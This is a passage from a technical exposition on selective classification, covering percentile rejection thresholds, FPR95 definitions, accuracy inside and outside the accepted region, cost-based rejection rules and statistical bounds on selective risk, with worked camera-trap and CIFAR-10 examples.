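and the rule rejects x when p(x) ≤ 0.05. Suppose 29 of 1,000 validation photos score at least as high as a new photo. The p-value is then 30/1,001, or 0.03, and the system rejects the photo. If 80 score at least as high, the p-value is 0.08 and the system accepts it.

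The p-value is neither the chance that the classifier is wrong nor the chance that the photo is from a familiar site. The test also limits only the false-alarm rate. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) point out in *The Signal in the Noise* that familiar data are enough to set this rate, but controlling the miss rate requires assumptions about the unfamiliar data.

In *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?*, Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021) measured both errors at this threshold. For their benchmark, UIMNET, they arranged ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a tree by visual similarity. They trained networks on 266 classes from one side of the first fork and used 266 from the other side as unseen classes. Because all the images come from the same collection, a score cannot separate the two groups just by detecting a different style of picture. They compared eight training methods and six main scores, setting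 each threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on validation images from the familiar classes.

The best score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. With this score and the larger of two networks, the rule accepted about 94% of test images from familiar classes under every training method reported. But it rejected only 31% to 40% of images from unseen classes, and the rest received labels that had to be wrong.

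A single network with ordinary training accepted 94.1% of the familiar images and rejected 38.2% of the unseen ones. In a batch of 900 familiar and 100 unseen images, it would reject about 53 familiar images and 38 unseen ones, so most of its rejections would be false alarms even though it rejects only about 6% of familiar images. The score still ranked the images fairly well, with a random unseen image scoring higher than a random familiar one 86.9% of the time. Many unseen images scored higher than a typical familiar image, but not higher than 95% of the familiar images.

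Coverage of familiar images was about one percentage point below target. The validation set had roughly 34,000 images and the test set about 13,000, so chance alone would produce errors of only about 0.2 points. The two sets were therefore probably not fully exchangeable. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz took the validation images from ImageNet's training collection and the test images from its validation collection. They also used the validation images to select models.

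### α95 and FPR95

OOD-detection papers often report FPR95, the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. Despite the similar name, it is an error rate rather than a threshold like α95. Computing it also requires OOD data, whereas α95 needs only the validation set.

FPR95 has two conflicting definitions, because researchers disagree about which inputs are the "positives":

| | ID inputs are positive | OOD inputs are positive |
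|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Accepts 95% of ID inputs | Rejects 95% of OOD inputs |
| FPR95 | Share of OOD inputs accepted | Share of ID inputs rejected |

The two definitions of FPR95 can give very different results for the same score. Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. One definition uses the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which is 1.64. Since 25% of OOD inputs fall below it, FPR95 is 25%. The other uses the threshold that rejects 95% of OOD inputs, which is −0.29. Since 61% of ID inputs lie above it, FPR95 is 61%.

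Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* that papers on OOD detection cite one another but switch between definitions of the positive class without saying so. For example, the paper that introduced the energy score for OOD detection treats ID inputs as positive, while other well-known papers treat OOD inputs as positive. Both definitions are still used. Novello and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, and so do Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) in *K4*, a system that looks for anomalies in computer logs. Chen and colleagues want to know how many false alarms operators would face if the system caught 95% of anomalies.

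Only the first definition uses a threshold like α95, although benchmarks usually compute it from the ID test data instead of a validation set. Under the first definition, the UIMNET network that rejected 38.2% of unseen images has an FPR95 of about 62%. To compute the threshold in the second definition, the operator of a new system needs examples of the unfamiliar data.

FPR95 is also a poor measure of a competence region, because the first definition counts every accepted OOD input as an error, even if the classifier labels it correctly.

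### Why 95, and what 90 or 99 would change

The choice of 95 appears to be a convention. A 5% false-alarm rate matches the usual significance level in statistics, and 95% was already a standard operating point in OOD detection through the FPR95 metric. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz note that their threshold is equivalent to a hypothesis test, but they do not derive the 95% figure from the harm caused by errors or rejections.

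The table compares three percentiles. Its last column uses the camera-trap classifier from earlier, with a 19.06% error rate at familiar sites, and assumes that every rejected label is wrong.

| Percentile | Fewest validation inputs | k for n = 1,000 | Standard deviation of coverage for n = 1,000 | Best possible accuracy on accepted familiar photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 9 | 901 | 0.9 points | 90% |
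| 95th | 19 | 951 | 0.7 points | 85% |
| 99th | 99 | 991 | 0.3 points | 82% |

Moving the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 90th doubles the number of familiar photos that someone has to check by hand, and moving it to the 99th cuts the number by four-fifths. Coverage varies least at the 99th percentile, but the rejection rate there is the least certain relative to its size. The threshold depends on the ten highest of the 1,000 scores, and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points is large compared with an expected rejection rate of 1%.

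Real confidence scores remove fewer errors than a perfect score would. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 tests, rejecting the images with the lowest softmax scores reduced the error rate from 6.79% at full coverage to 4.55% at 95% coverage, 2.89% at 90% and 1.78% at 85%. Per 100 images, rejecting the first five removed about 2.5 errors, and rejecting the next five removed about 1.7 more.

### How often methods meet their coverage targets

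Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of coverage on familiar data in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*. They compared 18 methods on 44 datasets, 20 of images and 24 of tables, with seven coverage targets from 70% to 99%. They split each dataset at random into 60% for training, 10% for setting the threshold, 10% for choosing training settings and 20% for testing. A few methods used cross-validation instead of the separate threshold set. The researchers then resampled each test set 100 times and recorded how often coverage reached the target.

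With no tolerance for a shortfall, the methods met their targets between 40% and 56% of the time on two-class problems, and between about 50% and 75% of the time on multiclass problems. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the best method on two-class problems, a deep ensemble, met its target 89% of the time. With two points, the best two-class result was 98%, and four methods always met their targets on multiclass problems. With five points, all but two did.

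Under the Beta distribution, the expected success rate at zero tolerance is about half. The percentile rule has no safety margin, so realized coverage falls slightly below the target almost as often as above it. For a 95% target, the chance of falling short is 44% with 100 validation inputs and 48% with 1,000. The 40% to 56% range is therefore no sign that the methods are faulty, and the size of a shortfall is more informative than how often one occurs.

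The 75% figure needs a different explanation. It comes from SCross, a method that sets its threshold by cross-validation. SCross trains several networks, each on part of the data, and pools their scores on the held-out parts. Each network has less training data than the final one, so it may be less confident, which would make the threshold too lenient and push coverage above the target. But on two-class problems SCross was among the two worst methods over the full range of tolerances, so its coverage did not always err on the safe side, above the target.

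An operator who needs at least 95% coverage, for instance because staff can check no more than 5% of the photos, can raise the threshold to leave a margin. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) uses the Beta distribution to find the smallest k for which coverage reaches the target with a chosen probability. With 1,000 validation photos and a required probability of 90%, k rises from 951 to 960. Average coverage becomes 95.9%, so the margin adds less than one percentage point of accepted photos, though these have some of the highest scores.

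Zwart also recommends an audit, which measures the fixed threshold's performance on data not used to choose it. The validation set can't be used for this, because α95 accepts about 95% of it by construction. If the rule accepts 470 of 500 familiar audit photos, or 94%, the 95% confidence interval for its true coverage runs from 91.5% to 95.9%. That result is consistent with a 95% target, but the audit is too small to rule out a shortfall of three points.

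## Reading accuracy inside and outside the region

A threshold divides a labeled test set into accepted and rejected inputs. Accuracy inside the region is the selective accuracy. Accuracy outside it is the share of rejected inputs that the classifier would have labeled correctly.

Write c for coverage, A for accuracy on all inputs, and A_in and A_out for accuracy inside and outside the region. Every right answer is either inside or outside, so

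A = c·A_in + (1 − c)·A_out.

Subtracting both sides from A_in gives the gain in accuracy from rejecting inputs:

A_in − A = (1 − c)(A_in − A_out).

The gain in accuracy from rejecting inputs outside the region is the share of inputs rejected, multiplied by the difference in accuracy between inputs inside and outside the region. For the 200 photos in the first section, coverage was 60%, and accuracy was 85% inside and 20% outside. The gain was 0.4 × 65 = 26 points, from 59% for all the photos to 85% for those accepted.

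Accuracy inside the region can exceed overall accuracy by at most 5 points at 95% coverage, and by at most 60 points at 40% coverage. A large gain can therefore come from a good score or from rejecting many inputs, and readers can't tell which without knowing the coverage.

### Two worked examples

Suppose a classifier is right on 9,000 of 10,000 familiar inputs, and the threshold rejects 500. Accuracy inside the region depends on how many of the 1,000 wrong answers are among those 500:

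| Rejected answers | Wrong answers left inside | A_in | A_out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: 50 wrong, 450 right | 950 of 9,500 | 90.0% | 90% | 0 points |
| Half wrong: 250 wrong, 250 right | 750 of 9,500 | 92.1% | 50% | 2.1 points |
| Best case: 500 wrong | 500 of 9,500 | 94.7% | 0% | 4.7 points |

An experiment in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gave results close to those in the middle row. The network labeled 92.92% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Gogulapati set candidate thresholds at every fifth percentile of the scores on 1,000 held-out images. When the score was the entropy of the softmax probabilities, one threshold, evidently the 95th percentile, accepted 9,397 test images. The network mislabeled 418 of these, so accuracy inside the region was 95.6%. Of the 603 rejected images, it had labeled 313 correctly, so accuracy outside was 52%. The result comes from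 a single training run.

Suppose 1,000 photos arrive from a new camera site, and the classifier labels 500 of them correctly. The region accepts 400 photos, of which 320 are labeled correctly, so accuracy inside the region is 80%. The other 180 correct labels are among the 600 rejected photos, so accuracy outside is 30%. The system therefore discards 36% of the classifier's correct labels, equal to 18% of all the photos.

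The gain here is 30 points, compared with 2.1 in the middle row of the table. But the difference between inside and outside accuracy is only slightly larger, at 50 points instead of 42, so almost all of the extra gain comes from rejecting 60% of the inputs instead of 5%.

Müller and colleagues call this gain on data from a new domain the OOD-gain. They also report an ID-gain, which is accuracy on the accepted OOD inputs minus accuracy on all ID inputs. If the classifier is 90% accurate on familiar photos, the new site has an OOD-gain of +30 points and an ID-gain of −10 points. Rejection has greatly improved accuracy at the new site, but the accepted answers are still less reliable than the classifier's answers on all photos from familiar sites.

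### The best possible curve

The best possible score for a given classifier would rank every right answer ahead of every wrong one. As long as coverage is no higher than A, the system would accept only right answers. Beyond that point it would have no right answers left to add, so its selective accuracy would be A/c. The ceiling at coverage c is therefore

min(1, A/c).

For the 10,000 familiar inputs, the ceiling on selective accuracy is 90/95, or 94.7%, as in the best case above. For the new camera site it is 100%, because coverage (40%) is below accuracy (50%). Rabanser and Papernot call the difference between the ceiling and the actual selective accuracy the selective-classification gap. It is 2.6 points in the middle row of the table and 20 points at the new site.

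Even an excellent score may be unable to reach the ceiling. Suppose a classifier is always right on the clear half of its inputs and right 60% of the time on the ambiguous half. Overall accuracy is 80%, and the ceiling at 80% coverage is 100%. But a score that accepts all the clear inputs first, then adds ambiguous ones to reach 80% coverage, gets only (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6)/0.8, or 85%. To do better, it would have to separate the ambiguous inputs that the classifier happens to get right from those it gets wrong.

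Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources:

- Label noise is the error rate that even an ideal classifier would have on the accepted inputs, because the input does not settle the label. With two classes, and η(x) for the probability of class 1, it is the average of 1 − max{η(x), 1 − η(x)} over the accepted inputs.
- Model limits are the extra errors that the actual classifier makes on the accepted inputs, compared with the ideal one.
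- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It compares the accepted inputs with an equally large group on which the classifier is most likely to be right.
- Sampling error comes from measuring accuracy on a finite test set. With n test inputs, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- Imperfect training and distribution shift make up the rest.

They present the sum of these terms as an upper limit on the gap, but their formula for model limits needs a correction. It averages the difference between η(x) and the probability that the classifier is right. If class 1 has a probability of 10% everywhere and the classifier always answers 1, this difference is zero. At 10% coverage the gap is then 90 points, but label noise contributes only 10 points and ranking error contributes none. The limit is valid if the formula uses the extra error rate instead, as in the list above.

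The terms also overlap. In the example with clear and ambiguous inputs, a random score at 50% coverage has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 20 points. Label noise among the accepted inputs accounts for all 20 points, and so does ranking error, because the bad ranking let the ambiguous inputs in. The terms add up to twice the actual gap, so they are more useful as a list of possible causes than as shares of a total.

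Rabanser and Papernot also varied some of the causes in experiments. Larger networks came closer to the ceiling on CIFAR-100 and on car photos, and noisier labels lowered the accuracy curve. Distribution shift widened the gap on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on tissue slides from a new hospital. A new domain therefore lowers the ceiling, because the classifier makes more errors, and also makes the score worse at distinguishing them from correct predictions.

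### How the summary measures differ

Selective risk at a fixed coverage describes a single operating point. Every accepted error counts equally, whether the classifier was very confident or the input fell only just inside the region. Fixing coverage also makes comparisons between scores fair, since each score rejects the same number of inputs. With a fixed threshold such as α95, different scores may reject different numbers of inputs on new data. If one score accepts 40% of the photos from a new site and another accepts 85%, the first may have a lower selective risk only because it rejects more.

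AURC, the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, gives very confident errors a lot of weight, because they count at every level, including levels where the system accepts few inputs. With N test inputs ranked from most to least trusted, an error at rank t adds

(1/N)·[1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N]

to AURC. With 1,000 inputs, an error at rank 1 adds 3.2 times as much as an error at rank 100.

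Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this weight is excessive. They replace selective risk with generalized risk, which is the share of all inputs that the system both accepts and gets wrong. It equals coverage times selective risk, so it is 8% at the new camera site (80 of 1,000 photos), where selective risk is 20%. The area under this curve, AUGRC, depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

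AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·A(1 − A) + ½(1 − A)².

Improving either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC, but does not always lower AURC. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10. One had higher accuracy and higher AUROC but a worse AURC, because of a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled. They also ranked 13 scores on six image datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

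Both areas, AURC and AUGRC, average over coverages that a 95th-percentile rule never uses on familiar data. In Gogulapati's results, adding a feature distance to the softmax scores raised AURC from 0.86% to 1.36% and, by the formula above, AUGRC from 0.75% to 1.03%. Most of the increase came from the most trusted images. With the 5,000 most trusted images accepted, there were 34 errors under the combined score and 8 under entropy. But at the threshold near 94% coverage, selective risk was 4.4% with either score. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes the same kind of conflict, in which a method has the better area because it is better at 50–70% coverage, but is worse at the 80% coverage that the system would use.

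AURC also depends heavily on the classifier's overall error rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) uses a normalized version in which a perfect ranking gets 0 and a random one gets 1. No measure based only on the order of right and wrong answers can reflect how harmful each error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage even if one system's errors are more harmful.

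Other measures look at the rejected inputs too. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, point out that perfect accuracy inside the region is not proof of a good rejection rule, because the rule may also have rejected many right answers. They propose two further measures:

- Classification quality is the share of inputs that the system handles correctly, by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one.
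- Rejection quality is the ratio of wrong to right answers among the rejected inputs, divided by the same ratio among all inputs. Random rejection gives a value of about 1.

| Case | Coverage | A_in | Classification quality | Rejection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, random rejection | 95% | 90.0% | 86% | 1 |
| Familiar, half the rejected answers wrong | 95% | 92.1% | 90% | 9 |
| Familiar, best case | 95% | 94.7% | 95% | Infinite |
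| New camera site | 40% | 80.0% | 74% | 2.3 |

Classification quality is higher than the classifier's ordinary accuracy only if more than half of the rejected answers are wrong. In the second row, both are 90%. This measure gives equal weight to rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one, which is often unrealistic.

Rejection quality depends strongly on how common errors are. At the new site, 70% of rejected answers are wrong, compared with 50% in the second row, but rejection quality is lower because errors are five times as common overall. Rejection quality is also infinite for any system that rejects only wrong answers, even if it rejects one and accepts hundreds of other wrong answers. Reporting coverage, accuracy inside the region and accuracy outside it avoids these problems, and every measure in the table can be calculated from those three numbers.

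### How uncertain accuracy outside the region is

A threshold that rejects 5% of a test set leaves few inputs for measuring accuracy outside the region. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that the sample size for such a measure is the number of inputs in the relevant subset, not in the whole test set. Accuracy outside the region therefore has a much wider confidence interval than accuracy inside it.

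The textbook interval, p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. If a test set has ten rejected inputs and the classifier is wrong on all of them, this formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if ten inputs had settled the matter. The Wilson interval gives 0% to 28%. Its formula is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. Anglin's simulations found it more accurate than the textbook interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for small evaluations with right-or-wrong answers.

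The table applies it to a classifier that is 90% accurate overall, with 5% of inputs rejected and half of the rejected answers wrong.

| Test inputs | Rejected | 95% interval for A_in (measured: 92.1%) | 95% interval for A_out (measured: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 87.4% to 95.2% | 24% to 76% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 90.2% to 93.7% | 37% to 63% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 91.5% to 92.6% | 46% to 54% |

A test set of 1,000 inputs is too small to tell whether the classifier is wrong on two-fifths or three-fifths of the rejected inputs. Measuring accuracy outside the region to within 5 points takes about 380 rejected inputs, which requires a test set of about 7,600. Even with Gogulapati's 603 rejected images, the interval is 48% to 56%, so it is unclear whether most of the rejected answers were right or wrong.

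These intervals assume that the test inputs are independent. Anglin found that the intervals need adjusting when several texts come from the same person. They also need adjusting for bursts of camera-trap photos, which aren't independent either.

### Accuracy inside is an average

A common mistake is to take the accuracy inside the region as the reliability of each accepted answer. Gogulapati's error counts show how far apart the two can be. Here are the 10,000 test images, ranked by entropy from most to least trusted:

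| Position in the ranking | Images | Wrong answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | 5,000 | 8 | 0.2% |
| 5,001 to 7,000 | 2,000 | 35 | 1.8% |
| 7,001 to 8,000 | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 8,001 to 9,000 | 1,000 | 183 | 18.3% |
| 9,001 to 9,397 (last accepted) | 397 | 137 | 34.5% |
| 9,398 to 10,000 (rejected) | 603 | 290 | 48.1% |

The error rate inside the region was 4.4%, but it was about 200 times as high in the last accepted group as in the first. The last accepted images resembled the rejected images more than typical accepted ones. A user who sees only "accepted" and "95.6% accurate" will trust the answers for these images far too much. The error rate can also differ between classes and between groups of inputs with similar scores.

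Showing a confidence with each accepted answer helps if the confidence is accurate. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. The answer "no cancer" will probably be right, and so count as correct when selective accuracy is measured. But a doctor would want to know about the 30% risk because it could change the patient's care.

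They therefore propose a different goal, selective calibration. If the model gives a group of accepted patients a 30% risk, about 30% of them should develop cancer. They train a separate network to reject inputs on which the model's confidence is likely to be inaccurate, using training data altered to imitate distribution shift. Across image and lung-cancer tasks, this reduced calibration error by 18–25% compared with simpler rules such as rejecting low-confidence inputs. Even with perfect selective calibration, patients with the same predicted risk may have different true risks.

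### Rejected answers are often right

Answers outside the region can still be right, and in Gogulapati's test, slightly more than half of them were. At a fixed rejection rate, rejected answers are more likely to be right when the classifier is more accurate. For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors on 10,000 familiar inputs. If the threshold rejects 500 of these inputs, at least 400 of the rejected answers must be right, so accuracy outside the region is at least 80%, however good the score is.

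Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"*, consider this undesirable and choose thresholds based on accuracy outside the region. They allow a rejected group only if its accuracy on labeled validation data is not significantly above 50% in a binomial test. At the 5% significance level, a rejected group of 500 may contain at most 267 correct predictions. Among the thresholds that pass, they choose those that give the highest accuracy inside the region.

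A 95th-percentile threshold offers no such control, because it is set without labels. It rejects about 5% of familiar data, so if the classifier's error rate on that data is below 2.5%, more than half of the rejected answers will be right, even if the score ranks every wrong answer above every right one. That may be acceptable where an error does much more harm than an unnecessary check.

Rejecting an input does not make it either correctly or wrongly classified. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) assigns rejected images to a radiologist and does not count them as diagnosed. Counted the same way, the 1,000 photos from the new camera site include 320 with correct labels, 80 with wrong labels and 600 that still need a label.

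## Thresholds set by cost or by a target error rate

A threshold at the 95th percentile fixes the share of familiar inputs that the system rejects. Many operators would rather start from what an error costs, or from how many errors they can tolerate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare three ways to pose the problem:

- Cost: put a price on each error and each rejection, and minimize the expected total.
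- Limited risk: set the highest selective risk allowed, and maximize coverage.
- Required coverage: set the lowest coverage allowed, and minimize selective risk.

Pugnana and colleagues give the example of a bank that screens loan applications. If its staff can review only 20% of them, the bank needs a coverage of 80%. If errors are its main concern, it can limit the risk instead, and the resulting coverage determines how many applications the staff must review.

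### Chow's rule

Write r(x) for the probability that the classifier's answer to input x is wrong. Suppose an error costs c_err, a rejection costs c_rej and a correct answer costs nothing. Accepting x then has an expected cost of r(x)·c_err, and rejecting it costs c_rej. The decision on one input doesn't affect the cost of any other, so the total is lowest when the system takes the cheaper option each time. It should therefore reject x when

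r(x) > c_rej / c_err.

Under Chow's rule, the rejection threshold depends only on the ratio of the cost of a rejection to the cost of a wrong label. If a wrong label costs ten times as much as a rejection, the system should reject every input with more than a 10% chance of error.

With two classes, an ideal classifier picks the likelier one, so its probability of error on any input is at most one half. If a rejection costs more than half as much as an error, the system should therefore always answer.

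When some errors are worse than others, r(x) becomes the lowest expected cost among the possible answers. Suppose missing a rare species costs 20, falsely reporting one costs 1, and rejecting a photo costs 0.5. For a photo with a 10% chance of showing the rare species, the answer "common" has an expected cost of 2 and the answer "rare" has an expected cost of 0.9. Rejecting the photo has a lower cost than either answer, even though the classifier is 90% sure that the animal is common.

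### When people handle the rejected inputs

A rejected input usually goes to a person, who takes time and also makes mistakes. If checking an input costs c_check and the person is wrong with probability h, a rejection costs c_check + h·c_err. Chow's rule then becomes: reject when

r(x) > h + c_check / c_err.

If a wrong label costs 10, a check costs 1, and people mislabel 4% of the images they check, a rejection costs 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.4, or 14% of the cost of an error. Accepting an image is therefore better only when the network's chance of mislabeling it is below 14%. In Gogulapati's CIFAR-10 test, the network's error rate was 5.5% on images 7,001 to 8,000 in the ranking and 18.3% on the next thousand, so the system should accept the first 8,000 images and reject the rest.

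| Images accepted | Errors by the network | Expected errors by people | Total cost | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 708 | 0 | 7,080 | 92.9% |
| 9,397 (95th percentile) | 418 | 24 | 5,023 | 95.6% |
| 9,000 | 281 | 40 | 4,210 | 96.8% |
| 8,000 (Chow's rule) | 98 | 80 | 3,780 | 98.2% |
| 7,000 | 43 | 120 | 4,630 | 98.4% |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 14,000 | 96.0% |

Accepting only 7,000 images instead of 8,000 gives slightly higher accuracy, because people make 15 fewer errors than the network on the extra thousand they check. But avoiding those errors saves only 150, while the extra checks cost 1,000.

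The combined accuracy in the last column is

c·A_in + (1 − c)·H,

where c is coverage, A_in is accuracy inside the region and H is the accuracy of people on the rejected inputs. The combination is more accurate than people working alone only if the classifier beats them on the accepted inputs. At the new camera site described earlier, the region accepted 40% of the photos with 80% accuracy. If biologists label 96% of photos correctly, the combined accuracy is 89.6%. The classifier saves them 400 of 1,000 checks, but total accuracy is 6.4 points lower than if they had checked every photo.

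People may also find the rejected inputs harder than average. If they mislabel 10% of the rejected CIFAR-10 images instead of 4%, a rejection costs 2 and the cut-off rises to a 20% chance of error. The lowest-cost policy is then to accept 9,000 images.

The person's error rate can also vary from input to input. If a photo is so blurred that the network is wrong 50% of the time and a biologist 48% of the time, a check reduces the expected cost of errors by only 0.2, which is less than its price of 1. Whether a check is worth its price therefore depends on the difference between the two error rates, which a score that tracks only the classifier's errors can't measure. Pugnana and colleagues describe a separate line of research, learning to defer, which also models the expert's errors to decide whether the classifier or the expert should answer each input.

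### Why the three problems have the same solution

Franc and colleagues proved that all three problems have an optimal rule of the same form. It accepts inputs whose r(x) is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and accepts those exactly at the threshold with a fixed probability. The penalty for rejecting an input, the risk limit or the required coverage determines only the threshold and that probability.

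Suppose a rule accepts a group of inputs with a 30% error rate and rejects an equally common group with a 10% error rate. Swapping the two groups reduces errors without changing coverage, so the original rule did not have the lowest risk at its coverage. The swap also lowers the total cost and, under a risk limit, allows the rule to accept more inputs. A rule that no such swap can improve must accept inputs in order of r(x).

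The threshold on r(x) is usually much higher than the permitted selective risk, because easy inputs lower the average. Suppose a classifier is always right on half of its inputs and wrong 20% of the time on the other half, and the selective risk may not exceed 5%. The best rule accepts all of the first half and a random third of the second, which gives a coverage of two-thirds and a selective risk of exactly 5%. Its threshold is 20%, four times the limit. Minimizing the risk at a required coverage of two-thirds gives the same rule. If the threshold is set by cost instead, this rule is optimal only when a rejection costs exactly 20% as much as an error, and accepting any other share of the second half is then equally good. When scores vary continuously, ties are rare and the random choice hardly matters.

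The result also holds for an imperfect classifier, with r(x) as that classifier's chance of error on x. An operator can therefore train the classifier first and choose the threshold later. A score s is enough to construct the best rule for any of the three problems if r(x) < r(x′) always implies s(x) < s(x′), even if s(x) doesn't equal r(x). Franc and colleagues call this a proper uncertainty score.

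The problems still differ in what an operator needs to find the threshold on such a score:

| Operator fixes | Rule optimizes | Needed to set the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an error and of a rejection | Expected cost | Accurate error probabilities, or labels to estimate them |
| Highest selective risk | Coverage | Labeled inputs |
| Lowest coverage | Selective risk | Unlabeled inputs |

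Calibration therefore matters when the threshold is set by cost, though not when it is set at a percentile. If a network is wrong on 30% of the inputs to which it assigns a 10% chance of error, an operator who sets the cut-off at 10% will accept many inputs that are too risky.

Franc and colleagues also proposed two ways to learn a proper score from labeled examples. One trains a model to predict the classifier's loss on each input, and the other minimizes an approximation of the area under the risk-coverage curve. They proved that both recover the correct order in the limit of unlimited data. With limited data, the two methods did worst on multiclass problems in the benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues, which divided each method's error rate by the error rate of always guessing the most common class. Reducing coverage from 99% to 70% lowered this ratio from 0.197 to 0.127 for maximum softmax,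 but left it at 0.256 for the loss-prediction method. This may be partly because both methods used half the training data to train the score, leaving only half for the classifier.

### Where α95 fits

The 95th-percentile rule is a case of the required-coverage problem, with a target of 95% on ID data. It gives the lowest possible risk at that coverage if the score ranks familiar inputs by their chance of error. A score designed to find unfamiliar inputs may not rank them this way.

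Setting the threshold at α95 does not control the error rate, even with a perfect ranking. For the camera-trap classifier from earlier, the error rate is about 15% at α95, and reducing it to 10% would require rejecting at least 10.1% of familiar photos. A classifier with a 3% error rate would meet a 10% limit without rejecting anything. Müller and colleagues also tried a threshold based on accuracy, which requires labeled validation data.

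α95 implies a cost of rejection relative to error, even though it doesn't set one explicitly. In Gogulapati's test, the error rate was 34.5% among the last 397 images accepted and 48.1% among those rejected. By Chow's rule, α95 would suit an operator for whom a rejection costs roughly a third to a half as much as an error. If an error costs as much as ten rejections, α95 accepts far too many images.

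### Bounding the error rate with labels

Suppose a biologist wants at most 10% of the accepted labels to be wrong. Labeling some photos by hand and choosing the loosest threshold with an observed error rate of 10% or less doesn't guarantee this. The observed rate can be low by chance, and choosing among many thresholds makes that more likely for the one chosen.

An exact binomial bound deals with the first problem. Fix a threshold, label a fresh sample of photos, and count the accepted photos m and the errors among them k. The upper bound b is the error rate at which a result this good would have probability δ:

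Σ_{j=0}^{k} (m choose j) b^j (1 − b)^{m−j} = δ.

The true error rate exceeds the bound b in at most a fraction δ of samples. A threshold passes if b is no higher than the limit.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ. For a 10% limit and δ = 0.05, the smallest sample that can pass is 29 accepted photos, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047 and 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. A sample of 29 with one error would fail the test.

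Now suppose the sample contains 179 accepted photos, 9 of them with wrong labels. The observed error rate is 5.0% and the bound is about 8.6%, below the 10% limit, so the threshold passes. It would still pass with up to 11 errors, an observed rate of 6.1%. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of 11 or fewer errors would be 4.9%, just under δ, while the chance of 12 or fewer would be 8.4%.

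### Testing many thresholds

The bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. To search for a good one, Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk:

1. Sort the m labeled inputs by score, and start with a threshold in the middle.
2. Count the accepted inputs and the errors among them, and compute the exact bound with δ/⌈log₂ m⌉ in place of δ.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a looser threshold halfway through the remaining range. Otherwise, try a stricter one.
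4. Stop after ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, and return the last threshold with its bound.

The search tests at most ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds, and each bound fails with probability at most δ/⌈log₂ m⌉, so the chance that any fails is at most δ. With 5,000 labeled inputs, the search takes up to 13 steps. For a 10% error limit and δ = 0.05, dividing δ by 13 raises the smallest error-free sample that passes from 29 accepted inputs to 53.

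On CIFAR-10, with a target of 1% and δ = 0.001, the algorithm found a threshold that accepted 78.6% of the test images with an error rate of 0.92%. But the reported bound of 0.99% seems too low. The threshold accepted about 3,911 of roughly 5,000 labeled images, with about 31 errors, and the formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts. The test result met the target, but the labeled data did not support guaranteeing it with 99.9% confidence.

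*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of threshold as a set of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that selective risk exceeds the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing so few errors if the risk were exactly at the limit, so a small p-value supports the threshold. A simple correction for testing N thresholds requires a p-value of at most δ/N. With 1,000 thresholds, a threshold with no observed errors then needs at least 94 accepted inputs to pass.

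Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty. The operator lists the thresholds before looking at the labels, usually from strictest to loosest, and tests each at the full level δ. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator can use any threshold that passed. A threshold that truly exceeds the limit can be chosen only if the first such threshold in the list passes its test, which has probability at most δ. However, very strict thresholds may accept too few labeled inputs to pass, and one early failure ends the search. In an ImageNet experiment with 5,000 labeled images and a limit of 15%, Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images.

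They also combined a rule very similar to α95 with a second guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the system could reject at most 5% of familiar images as OOD. For the images it accepted, it returned a set of candidate labels that could miss the true label at most 1% of the time. Both limits had to hold at once in at least 90% of calibration samples. This is stricter than the ordinary percentile rule, which meets its 5% figure only on average. With 8,000 labeled images, the method met both limits at the required rate and rejected more than 99% of downsized ImageNet photos.

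The basic approach remains in use. *SIFT* (2026), which verifies the written reasoning of language models, picks the lowest confidence threshold that passes a binomial certificate. This threshold accepts the most cases of any that pass.

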